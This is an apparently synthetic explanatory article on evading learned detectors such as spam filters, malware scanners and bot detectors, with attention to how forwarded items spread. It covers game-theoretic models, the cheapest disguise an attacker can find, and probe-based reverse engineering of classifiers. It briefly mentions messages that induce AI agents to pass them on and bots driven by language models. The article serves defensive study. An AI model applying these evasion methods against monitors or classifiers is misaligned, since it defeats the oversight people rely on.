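# How attackers evade learned detectors while their content still spreads

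## What is evasion of a learned detector, and what does spread add?

A learned detector is a program that classifies items as malicious or benign, trained on examples that people have labelled. Mail services use detectors against spam and fraud, security companies against malicious software, and social media platforms against fake accounts and propaganda. Evasion means altering a malicious item so that an already trained detector classifies it as benign. NIST (2025), the US agency for technical standards, dates early demonstrations of evasion against spam filters to 2004.

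Much of the research on evasion covers only whether an item gets past the detector. But recipients can forward an item that passes. The attacker then wants reach (the number of people, accounts or machines that get the item) as well as concealment, and the defender may encounter the same item again each time it is forwarded.

The problem arises in several settings. In email, a phishing message tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. It can take over the reader's account and go out again to the owner's contacts, as Gozzi and Perra (2025) model in *Controlling the spread of deception-based cyber-threats on time-varying networks*. Malware writers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise the code until no scanner flags it, according to *Trident* (2026). On social media, the item may be a post in an influence operation, a coordinated campaign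 to sway opinion by accounts that hide who runs them. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, cite the 3,841 accounts that Twitter tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency after the 2016 US election. Bot detectors classify whole accounts instead of single posts, and *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes bots that use language models to adapt how they write and behave. AI agents are programs built on language models that read messages and act on them, and *AgentWorm* (2026) describes how a malicious message can induce one agent to send it on to others.

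### One spam message

Fawcett's *“In vivo” spam filtering* gives "Refinance your mortgage" as an example of the predictable subject lines in early spam. A filter classifies such a message by its features, the measurable properties of an item, which here are the words.

Suppose the filter uses naive Bayes, a common early method, and starts from even odds that any message is spam. In its training mail, "refinance" appeared nine times as often in spam as in legitimate messages, "mortgage" four times as often, and "click" twice as often. Naive Bayes treats the words as independent evidence and multiplies these ratios, so a message containing all three has odds of 9 × 4 × 2, or 72 to 1, of being spam. Those odds are the message's score, the number a detector gives an item, where a higher score means the item is more likely to be malicious.

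The mail service must still choose a threshold, the score at which it acts. The choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A false positive is a benign item that the detector treats as malicious, and a false negative, or miss, is a malicious item that it passes. Fawcett supposes, for illustration, that losing a legitimate message is about ten times as bad as delivering a piece of spam. The service should then block a message only when the odds of spam exceed ten to one. The loan advertisement scores 72, so the filter blocks it.

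The spammer now writes "re.fin.ance". People can still read the word, but that string wasn't in the filter's training data, so the filter gives it no weight. The odds of spam fall to 4 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is still a probability of eight in nine. The message goes through because the service set the threshold higher than that to protect legitimate mail, and the spammer only had to get below it.

Developers countered this trick by making filters strip out stray punctuation and count it as further evidence of spam. Spammers responded by padding messages with innocent words. Little of this takes mathematics. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it by cropping, masking or blurring images. None of the attackers seems to have computed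 an optimal change, though much of the research literature is about computing such changes.

### Changing the item or changing the detector

The spammer in this story never touched the filter. An attacker who can reach the training data can instead poison the detector by corrupting the examples so that it learns incorrectly. NIST distinguishes the two attacks by timing, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vorobeychik, 2023) distinguishes them by what the attacker chooses. An evader takes the detector's learned parameters as fixed and looks for a feasible change to the item that produces the wanted verdict. A poisoner chooses a change to the data set, which affects the parameters through training. Poisoning is generally much harder to compute, because judging any candidate change requires working out what the detector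 would learn from it.

Evasion makes a detector miss harmful items, while poisoning can do that or make it flag benign ones. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, reports poisoning attacks of the second kind on SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable, and a more focused attack kept victims from receiving particular legitimate messages 90% of the time.

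The distinction between evasion and poisoning blurs once a defender retrains on incoming items, because what an attacker sends today may be training data next month. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, study a case where one alteration serves both purposes. Adding it to malware may get the malware past the existing detector. Adding it to harmless programs that the defender later trains on can make the next detector associate the alteration with harmless programs, even though the training labels are correct. An attacker still needs a way into the training set to poison a detector, whereas any spammer can attempt evasion just by sending something.

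### Drift and adaptation

Detectors can become less accurate even when nobody is trying to evade them. In April 2003, Fawcett recalls, sellers used spam to advertise packs of playing cards that showed "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign faded quickly, and few of its distinctive words remained useful for predicting spam. The word "christmas" becomes much more common in spam late in the year. The proportion of spam also changes, and in one user's mailbox the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month. Benign items change too, and *ADAPT* (2025) notes that ordinary software updates alter the features that malware detectors rely on. Researchers call such change over time concept drift.

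An adaptive attacker chooses or changes the attack in response to the detector in use. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) distinguished the resulting change in the data from ordinary concept drift, and the rest of the subject builds on that distinction. Learning methods designed for concept drift allow the data to change over time, but they do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the data would have changed if the defender had deployed a different detector. Christmas spam would have arrived in December under any filter, but spammers write "re.fin.ance" only to get past a filter that checks words.

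The standard response to drift is to gather fresh examples and retrain. This brings a detector up to date after a seasonal change, but an adaptive attacker reacts to the retrained detector by changing again. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) adds that the adversary chooses when to change, so a defender who waits to measure the shift always responds late.

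*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys a general theory of predictions that alter what they predict. In its notation, D(θ) is the data that a defender will meet after deploying a detector with parameters θ. Under ordinary drift, D can change over time but does not depend on θ. This dependence can arise without malice, as when drivers who all follow a navigation system's advice jam the road it recommended. Repeated retraining may settle on a stable detector, one that is the best available for the data that results from deploying it. But a different detector, which would lead to different data, may make fewer serious errors overall, and a defender who only retrains on incoming data may never find it.

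Game theory has a standard model for choosing a detector with the attacker's response in mind. In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits first, and the other side, the follower, sees that move before responding. Here the defender leads by deploying a detector, and the attacker follows by changing the item. The attacker's best response is the change that serves the attacker best against that detector. A far-sighted defender compares detectors by how they perform after the best response to each. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) credits Brückner and Scheffer with introducing the version for learned predictors in 2011.

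Suppose a mail service can deploy a filter that reads words, which catches 95% of today's spam, or a filter that checks where links lead, which catches 85%. Spammers can easily reword their messages, and once they do, the word filter catches only 40%. If moving their shop to a new web address would cost them more than it earns, they leave the links alone, and the link filter still catches 85%. The service should then choose the link filter, even though the word filter does better in every test on past mail. In practice, a defender has to guess the attacker's costs, and an attacker rarely sees the whole detector. The 2004 game by Dalvi and colleagues explicitly includes such costs for both sides.

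### What forwarding adds

The recipient of the reworded message might forward it to three colleagues, and one of them might forward it to two more people. The natural way to describe this spread is as a network, which is a set of nodes (people, accounts or machines) joined by edges along which an item can pass. Edges may have a direction. In Gozzi and Perra's model, a compromised account endangers the people it writes to, but writing to it carries no risk.

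A cascade is the chain of forwards that starts from one item. This one has six nodes and five edges. Its depth, the longest path from the first recipient, is two, and its breadth, the largest number of nodes at any one level, is three. On social media, analysts often have to infer the edges. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) makes a reasonable guess by linking each repost to the account the reposter follows that had shared the post most recently, or to the original post if there is no such account.

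Whether an item keeps spreading depends on its reproduction number, the average number of new nodes to which each recipient passes it on. In the simplest case, this is the number of contacts each spreader makes multiplied by the probability that a contact becomes a spreader, which is how *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (2026) calculates it. With 20 contacts and a probability of 4%, the reproduction number is 0.8. Each round of forwarding then reaches fewer new nodes on average than the last, and one starting node leads to an average total of five nodes, including itself (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...). With a probability of 8%, the reproduction number is 1.6, and the tenth round alone would reach about 110 new nodes on average. An item is certain to die out if its reproduction number is 1 or less. If the number is above 1, the item may still die out early by chance, but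 it can also keep growing until few new recipients remain.

One finished cascade is not enough to estimate this number. Every node except the first was reached by exactly one forward, so the average is just under one forward per node, however large the cascade grew. A cascade of six nodes, for example, has five forwards.

In Gozzi and Perra's model, spread also depends on time, because a compromised account keeps sending until its owner notices. If the owner writes to ten people a day, 5% of them fall for the trick, and the owner takes three days to notice, the reproduction number is 10 × 0.05 × 3, or 1.5. Anything that shortens those three days, including detection, lowers the reproduction number.

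### What each side wants

An attacker who relies on forwarding has three aims: to get the item past the detector, to keep its harmful effect, and to make people or machines pass it on. A spammer who mails a million addresses directly doesn't need anyone to forward the message.

Evading a detector conflicts with keeping the content effective. Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer will not change a message so much that it no longer sells the product. The constraint is stricter for malware, because an altered program must still run. In one of the malware collections that Yang and colleagues use, the attacker can safely modify only 17 of the 2,381 features that the detector examines. Theoretical work usually measures how much an attacker has changed an item by the distance between its feature lists before and after the change. Vorobeychik concedes that this measure is widely understood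 not to capture whether the harmful part still works.

Changes that help a message evade the detector can also make people less likely to share it. "Re.fin.ance" is legible, but it looks like spam, and few people would send it to a colleague. Harm and spread can conflict too. A phishing attack that empties an account at once alerts the owner, and the forwarding stops. Tian and Rizoiu, who study influence operations, give their simulated attackers separate goals of reach and evasion so that they can observe how each affects the other. That is the right way to set the problem up, since how badly the goals conflict has to be measured.

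The defender wants to stop malicious items, let benign ones spread, and act in time. Tian and Rizoiu turn these goals into a scoring rule. Their simulated detector reads an account's posts one at a time and at each step may flag the account, clear it, or wait. A correct decision adds 1 point, a false alarm subtracts 1, a miss subtracts 2, and each step of waiting subtracts a small amount. Waiting brings more evidence, but it also gives a malicious account more time to operate.

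In that rule a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, whereas in Fawcett's illustration a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. Both are sensible in their original settings, because a propaganda account that is missed goes on posting, and a legitimate message that is blocked may have been important. But Fawcett treats a miss lightly because it only slightly irritates the user who sees it, which assumes that the message goes no further. At a reproduction number of 0.8, the same miss reaches five people on average. Forwarding also makes false alarms worse, since blocking a legitimate warning at its first hop keeps it from everyone further along. When an item's reproduction number is above 1, the harm from a miss depends on how many people the item can still reach and how soon somebody stops it, so it has no fixed value.

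## How does the classic model turn detection into a game?

In 2004, developers still rebuilt spam filters by hand after each new trick, and Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate part of that work. They specified what the defender and the attacker each gain and lose, computed the attacker's best response to an ordinary filter, and then computed the best filter against that response. Much of the later theory is either an extension of their model or an objection to one of its assumptions.

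### What each side gains and pays

In the model, an item x is a list of features and is either malicious (+) or innocent (−). The defender receives a payoff for each verdict. In the spam experiments, the payoff was 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a miss, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for a false positive, depending on the run. The defender also pays to measure each feature. That cost is negligible for words in an email, but in counter-terrorism, another application Dalvi and colleagues had in mind, measurement can require staff and expensive equipment.

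The attacker's payoff rises for each malicious item that passes (by 20 in the experiments) and falls for each feature changed. The reductions for several changes are added together. The attacker can't alter innocent items. When a filter blocks a legitimate message, the defender loses at least 10 and the spammer gains nothing, so the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites.

The detector is naive Bayes, which multiplied ratios to score the loan advertisement. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

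log odds of x = ln [P(+)/P(−)] + the sum over features of ln [P(feature value | +)/P(feature value | −)]

The defender's payoffs set the threshold. Flagging an item is worthwhile when the odds that it is malicious exceed the extra loss from a false positive divided by the extra loss from a miss. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the threshold is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, it is about 500 to 1. The gap is the item's log odds minus the logarithm of the threshold, and the detector flags the item when the gap is positive.

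The loan advertisement had odds of 72 to 1 and the threshold was 10 to 1, a gap of just under 2.0 in log odds. Misspelling "refinance" lowers the log odds by 2.2, which is enough to get below the threshold. Disguising both "mortgage" and "click" would also work, lowering them by about 2.1, but it takes two changes instead of one.

### The cheapest disguise

The attacker now has to close the gap as cheaply as possible. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. For every possible change, let δ be 1 if the attacker makes it and 0 otherwise. The attacker then chooses the δs to

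minimise the sum of (cost × δ), subject to the sum of (reduction in log odds × δ) ≥ gap,

with at most one new value for each feature. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, since nobody can make half a change.

Suppose the gap is 3.0 and three changes are available. Change A lowers the log odds by 2.0 at cost 1, B lowers them by 1.5 at cost 1, and C lowers them by 3.2 at cost 3. Neither A nor B is enough alone. C is enough, but A and B together lower the log odds by 3.5 at a cost of 2, so they are the lowest-cost disguise. The attacker makes both changes only if evasion is worth more than 2, and otherwise leaves the item unchanged.

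Taking the changes in order of reduction per unit of cost does not always find the lowest-cost set. It finds A and B here, but if the gap is 3.6, A and B fall just short. The method then adds C, for a total cost of 5, although A and C alone would close the gap for 4. The general problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a quick method. Dalvi and colleagues prove this by showing that any knapsack problem, which involves choosing objects to pack in a bag of limited capacity so that their total value is highest, can be written as a camouflage problem.

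This gives the defender little protection, because an attacker can get as close as necessary to the lowest-cost disguise by dynamic programming, which builds the answer up from smaller problems. The attacker rounds log odds to whole units. With units of 0.1, for example, the gap becomes 30 units. The algorithm then takes the features one at a time and keeps a table of the lowest cost of achieving each reduction with the features so far. With A alone, any reduction up to 20 units costs 1, and larger ones are impossible. Adding B makes reductions of 21 to 35 units possible at cost 2. When the algorithm reaches C, it compares the cost of 2 already in the table for 30 units with C's cost of 3, and keeps the 2. The work grows with the size of the gap in units and the number of possible feature values, whereas checking every combination would take twice as long with each extra feature. Finer units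 give a more accurate answer but take longer.

### Working back to the originals

A defender who knows the attacker's costs can run the same calculation and predict how the attacker will disguise each malicious item. Innocent items and the share of malicious items don't change, so the defender only has to update the probability, in the naive Bayes calculation, that a malicious item looks like the item x′ that has just arrived. This is the sum of the probabilities of all the malicious originals that the attacker would turn into x′, including x′ itself if the attacker would have left it unchanged.

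Suppose the defender receives the item that results from changes A and B. Its log odds are 0.5 below the threshold, so the ordinary filter passes it. The attacker might have made both changes, only A, only B, or neither, because the original already looked like this. Suppose also that in untouched mail, 10 malicious items look like this one for every 3 innocent ones. Those odds, 3.3 to 1, are below the threshold of 5.5 to 1. But if the three kinds of original that needed a disguise add another 20 malicious items, the odds after the attack are 30 to 3, or 10 to 1, and the adversary-aware detector flags the item.

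Checking every possible original would take far too long, but Dalvi and colleagues prove a result that shortens the search. If x′ is the easiest disguise for an original that needs several changes, it is also the easiest disguise for that original with some of the changes already made. The defender can therefore test single changes first and discard every combination that contains a failed one. The proof assumes that changing a feature in two steps never takes less effort than changing it directly. In the experiments, counting only the originals one change away was enough for good classification.

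### The spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. They simulated three attacks. In one, the spammer could add up to 20 words. In another, the cost depended on the length of the added words, up to 200 characters in all. In the third, the spammer could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the filters missed these numbers of spam messages:

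| Attack | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, and the aware filter reduced misses to about their level before the attack. The aware filter recovered less when the attacker used synonyms. The defender's payoff scale understates how badly the ordinary filter failed. A filter that catches no spam still averages about 0.66 per message out of a maximum of 1, because most of the mail is legitimate and each miss subtracts only 1.

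The aware filter also produced fewer false positives, with none under the word-adding attack compared with two for the ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate. The ordinary filter caught 387 of the original spam messages, but the spammer had a worthwhile disguise for each, so the model's formula assigns zero probability to meeting any of them undisguised. If a spammer who didn't know about the aware filter sent those originals, all 387 would get through. The aware filter works against the attacker it predicts, so a mail service would also need to keep the ordinary filter running to catch unaltered spam.

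### When the game repeats

In a further experiment, the two sides kept adapting. In each round, the attacker trained a naive Bayes model on the labels assigned by the defender's latest filter and used that model to compute disguises. The defender then built an aware filter to counter those disguises. The aware filter did better than ordinary naive Bayes in every round, but in the word-adding game the two sides never settled, and the defender's average payoff alternated between two values.

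The cycle arises because the spammer pads messages with the words the current model rates as most innocent. Once those words fill the spam, the next model no longer rates them as innocent, and the spammer drops them. After they disappear from spam, they are rated as innocent again, and the spammer goes back to them. Each model was trained only on the latest round's mail. Training on older mail as well might damp the cycle, but Dalvi and colleagues did not try this.

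Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, study when repeated retraining converges in general. Convergence depends on a number ρ, which is larger when the data change more in response to a change in the detector. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for suitably smooth problems, retraining converges whenever ρ is below 1 and can fail to converge when ρ equals 1.

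A detector with a single weight shows why. Suppose that whenever the defender deploys weight w, attackers react so that the best weight for the new data is −ρw. If ρ is 0.5 and the defender starts at 1, retraining gives −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125, approaching zero. If ρ is 1, the weight alternates between −1 and 1 forever. The spam game alternated in much the same way, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it because a naive Bayes filter that counts words doesn't meet the theorem's smoothness conditions.

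Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure is likely to find, in every case, the stable point that plain retraining misses. Even when ρ is only slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable detector is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in games where the players' interests are not exactly opposed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. This result concerns the hardest cases, so a particular spam filter may have a stable point that is easy to find, but a defender can't assume that retraining will lead to one.

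### One exchange, known costs

Dalvi and colleagues considered looking for a Nash equilibrium, but the number of possible detectors grows very quickly. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible items, and a detector can flag any subset of them, so five features already allow more than four billion detectors. Using an equilibrium strategy also means assuming that the opponent plays perfectly, which they thought highly unrealistic. They settled for a single exchange, in which the attacker responds to an ordinary filter and the defender responds to that attack.

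The attacker assumes that the defender is naive, which is reasonable when the aware filter first goes live but less so a month later. In the repeated game, the attacker studies the new filter's verdicts but still models it as naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues justify this simplification by reporting that the naive Bayes copies performed about as well as the real filters. An attacker who modelled the aware filter itself might still find disguises that the copy doesn't reveal. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) object that each side in the main model adapts only once. They compute the equilibria of a related game and find that the defender has to randomize.

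In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton ask whether the contest has to go on for ever. The attacker moves first, by choosing how to transform malicious items, and the defender then fits the best detector. They simulated this with six invented numerical features. When the two kinds of error were equally harmful to the defender, an attacker who changed nothing earned 0.193 per malicious item. This rose to 0.495 when changes carried no penalty. When each unit of change reduced the profit from an item by 0.2, the best transformation they found earned only 0.204, so the attacker had little to gain from making changes. They conclude that a defender should choose features by how well they work at equilibrium, and give the sender's network address as an example of a feature that is hard to change.

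The lesson about features that are hard for attackers to change is sound, but the order of moves is doubtful. If attackers revealed their next move before the defender trained a detector, the defender would face an ordinary learning problem with known data. A mail service usually has to deploy its filter before it sees that move.

Both players in the model also have full information. The attacker knows every parameter of the filter, and the defender knows the attacker's costs and payoffs. Later work on attackers who can only probe the filter drops the first assumption. Dalvi and colleagues accept that full information is unlikely in practice, but think that each side can make a rough guess. They assumed a cost of 1 for each added word and a value of 20 for evasion, and did not measure how padding affects a spammer's sales.

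This part of the model fits even less well when readers forward messages. The attacker earns 20 for any message that passes, regardless of who reads it or what they do next. Suppose instead that the payoff is proportional to the number of people reached. If a disguise makes readers half as likely to forward a message, a reproduction number of 0.8 falls to 0.4, and the average reach falls from five people to 1.7. The disguise therefore reduces the payoff by two-thirds, which is a larger absolute loss for a more valuable message. A fixed cost for each change can't represent this. The program would need costs that depend on how the whole altered message spreads, and these may not be the sum of separate costs for each feature.

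### Committing first

The aware filter of 2004 responds to an attack that the defender has already worked out, and it may not work well once the attacker responds again. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) make the defender the leader of a Stackelberg game, who chooses the detector's weights by anticipating the sender's best response.

Their model also departs from earlier work that assumed the worst case, in which the attacker wants to hurt the defender as much as possible. A fraudster wants money from stolen accounts, which is different from wanting the mail service to make mistakes. Preparing for the worst case may therefore protect against attacks that nobody has a reason to make.

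The model nests one optimisation problem inside another, because the defender must solve the sender's problem to judge any set of weights. Such problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer make theirs manageable by penalising the sender by the squared distance between the old and new feature lists. The sender's best move is then to shift each message along the direction of the detector's weights, which changes its score the most for a given distance. If the sender's benefit also falls in proportion to the score, all messages with the same stakes shift by the same amount. The defender's solution is then equivalent to an existing type of filter that uses a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

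They tested the approach on four email collections, training each filter on small samples drawn from the oldest 4,000 messages and testing it on later mail in order of arrival. They scored the filters by F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam flagged. The best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than a support vector machine, a standard classifier, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against a filter based on Nash equilibrium, it did significantly better in 16 and significantly worse in 14. The worst-case version did significantly worse than the Nash filter in 57 comparisons and significantly better in 2. In a collection that covered only about three months, most methods performed alike. On the collection where they varied the number of training messages, the advantage also shrank as that number grew.

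A strength of these results is that they use real mail, from as late as 2010. But the senders wrote that mail in response to the filters in use at the time and had not seen the filters under test. The experiment therefore shows that planning for an adversary helps a filter stay accurate as mail changes, but it does not test the central claim that a filter still works when senders respond to that specific filter.

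### Strategic classification

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) study a broader version of the problem, in which the people trying to influence a verdict may be students or loan applicants as well as spammers. They mistakenly describe the 2004 game as zero-sum, though its payoffs are not opposites. Their own game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant may then alter an input at a cost. Contestant receives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it makes a change only if the cost is less than 2. Jury wants the verdict to match the original input's true class.

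In the model's example, a school has noticed that students from homes with many books do well. Suppose it wants to admit students whose homes have more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04 on the payoff scale. A family will then buy up to 49 books to get in, but not 50. The school should therefore publish a cutoff of 150. Families with 101 or more books will buy enough to reach it and families with 100 or fewer won't, so the school will admit exactly the students it wants.

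This works because the cost of a change depends only on how much higher the new state's cost is than the old one's. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable. They prove that Jury can then score each input by its cost and search for a single cutoff, however many features there are. With more general costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues add that it is also hard in general to find a classifier that no single label change would improve, so improving a classifier in small steps may not reach one efficiently either.

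*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separable costs unrealistic because they make moving between any two inputs free in at least one direction. The objection is strong if cost means effort, since rewriting a message takes work in either direction. It is weaker if cost means lost revenue, as in the spam experiment by Hardt and colleagues, because removing the link to a malicious site costs the spammer income and putting it back does not.

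A more serious difficulty for spam filtering is that the book example relies on honest families adapting too. A family with 120 books gets in only by buying 30 more, but most people who send legitimate email don't study the filter and rewrite their messages to satisfy it. If the service raises its standard to allow for spammers' adjustments, some legitimate messages will fall short, causing false positives. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, innocent items never change, which is closer to how mail works.

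Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned a rough cost to changing each of 15 features, such as a low cost for adding words and a high cost for removing a link or contact details. They then simulated spammers whose true costs differed from the ones the algorithm had used. The method still beat a support vector machine, even when spammers could make only small changes. This suggests that a defender may not need to know the costs precisely, although the experimenters chose which errors to test.

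### When the defender does not know the attacker

A defender can also treat the attacker's costs as uncertain from the start, as in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019). Adversarial risk analysis is a method for advising one side of a conflict that treats the other side's decision as random. It drops the common knowledge assumption that both players know each other's payoffs and beliefs.

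Naveiro and colleagues' detector also works back from the received message to its possible originals. Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model includes an original only if the attacker would certainly turn it into this message, whereas Naveiro and colleagues weight each original by the probability that the attacker would do so. To estimate this probability, the defender simulates many attackers (1,000 in the experiments) with varying costs, payoffs and beliefs, and counts how many would turn the original into the received message. If 300 of the 1,000 would, the original's usual probability is multiplied by 0.3. When the defender is certain about the attacker, every weight is 0 or 1, and the method selects the same originals as the 2004 model.

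The weights also make the aware filter less likely to miss undisguised spam, since some of the imaginary attackers may leave their message unaltered. How much this helps depends on how widely the defender lets the imaginary attackers vary.

In one test the attacker could add at most two words to each spam message. In two of the three mail collections, Ling-Spam and a set of emails from the energy company Enron, this got every spam message past ordinary naive Bayes. The new detector missed 5.7% of the spam in Ling-Spam and 30.5% in the Enron set. It also flagged 13.2% of the legitimate Enron messages, which is less than the 28.3% that ordinary naive Bayes flagged but still far too many for a working mail service.

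Naveiro and colleagues also compared their detector with a game-theoretic one that assumed common knowledge, testing both against attackers that differed from what the defender expected. When the attacker behaved almost as predicted, the two did about equally well, and a defender who allowed for too much uncertainty lost some accuracy. As the attacker departed further from the prediction, the game-theoretic detector got worse while theirs stayed above 87% accuracy. They varied only the attacker's belief about how likely the detector was to flag a given message. The defender's guesses were still centred on the right value, so the test doesn't show what happens when a defender is confidently wrong.

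That belief is also the hardest thing to model, because the attacker's expectations about the detector depend on what they think the defender expects, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information and assuming as little as possible there.

The method also requires a lot of computation, because the defender must simulate attackers for each possible original of each message. Sampling half of the originals roughly halved the typical running time, and accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 90.5% in a test with one added word. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) simulate attacks during training instead, which makes the approach usable for large problems. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) shows that adversarial training, the common practice of training a detector on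 attacked examples, is a limiting case of a model in which the defender is uncertain about the attacker's strategy.

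## How much must an attacker know about the detector?

In the 2004 game, the attacker knew every weight in the filter. A real spammer usually starts with only one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and a test account on the same mail service. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out how much an attacker can achieve with these resources.

Lowd and Meek called the task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. The attacker sends probes, which are items submitted to a detector to learn how it decides, and gets back only a verdict. The attacker wants an item that passes and is as close as possible, or nearly so, in usefulness to the one they would ideally send. Lowd and Meek call a family of detectors ACRE learnable if the attacker can always find such an item with a polynomial number of probes, one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number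 of features and the length of the detector's description. Trying every combination of words would take exponentially many probes.

Evading the detector is easier than copying it, because the attacker needs only one low-effort way past it and doesn't have to know how it treats most other items.

### Locating a linear detector

A linear detector, such as naive Bayes in its logarithmic form, adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker can turn the blocked loan advertisement, one word at a time, into a lunch invitation that the filter passes. At some step the verdict flips, so the word changed at that step must carry weight. The message is now close to the boundary between blocked and passed, where probes are most informative because small changes affect the verdict.

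If features are continuous, meaning they can change by degrees, the attacker can measure how far each one has to move before the verdict flips again. A feature that flips it after a short move has a large weight. Each measurement takes few probes, because the attacker can keep halving the range in which the flip must lie. When the penalty to the attacker for a change is proportional to its size, the disguise with the lowest penalty alters a single feature, the one with the most weight per unit of penalty. Lowd and Meek prove that the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the lowest penalty for any ε above zero, so an ε of 0.1 means at most 10% above the minimum. The proof assumes that this one feature can move as far as necessary, but few features of a real message can.

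Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder because they cannot change gradually. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is quick in every case. The attacker can still find a good disguise without knowing which words matter. They start from the innocent message and treat it as the advertisement with many changes. They then undo a change, or replace two changes with one, wherever the result still passes.

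Once neither step works, the disguise has at most twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the best disguise needs 10 changes and the current one has 25. Some change in the shorter list must then do more to evade the detector than some pair in the longer list, so it could replace that pair. This guarantee applies when every change is equally undesirable to the attacker.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. The filters were a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, both common linear classifiers. The simulated spammer could use a dictionary of 23,000 words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. Every word in these lists was a feature in the filters.

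| Word list | Filter | Median changes | Median probes | Most probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

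For every combination, the typical disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. Random words worked about as well as common ones, so the spammer needed little knowledge of the filter's vocabulary. These figures exclude the runs in which the method never found a word that flipped the verdict (16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy). On the other hand, the filters flagged 10% of legitimate mail. A real service would set a higher threshold to avoid that, so spam would need less disguise.

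### Curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to detectors whose boundary can curve. The extension requires only that either the blocked items or the passed items form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. An anomaly detector that passes everything within some distance of normal traffic meets this requirement.

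Suppose the blocked set is convex and the costs of separate changes add up. The attacker picks a budget and tries spending all of it on one feature at a time, upwards and then downwards. If the detector blocks every probe, it also blocks every way of dividing the budget among several features, because the blocked set is convex. The attacker then tries a larger budget. If a probe passes, the budget is enough, and the attacker tries a smaller one, repeating the process to close in on the minimum. With 1,000 features, starting bounds that differ by a factor of 1,024, and a tolerance of 10%, this takes seven rounds and at most 14,000 probes. No method can guarantee success with fewer than 1,000 probes.

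The attacker never has to map the boundary, which for convex sets in general can take exponentially many probes. But even a polynomial number of probes can be impractical. When the passed items form the convex set, the number of probes that Nelson and colleagues' method needs grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features, and 1,000 to the fifth power is 10¹⁵. If the blocked set is convex and the attacker measures changes by straight-line distance, the number can grow exponentially, because testing one feature at a time no longer rules out evasion through small changes to several features at once.

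Both sets of proofs assume that the detector stays fixed and answers consistently, and that the attacker knows the features and can send as many probes as needed. Nelson and colleagues also leave out the attacker's need for secrecy, though they note that probes close to the intended attack make its purpose easier to infer.

### Four grades of knowledge

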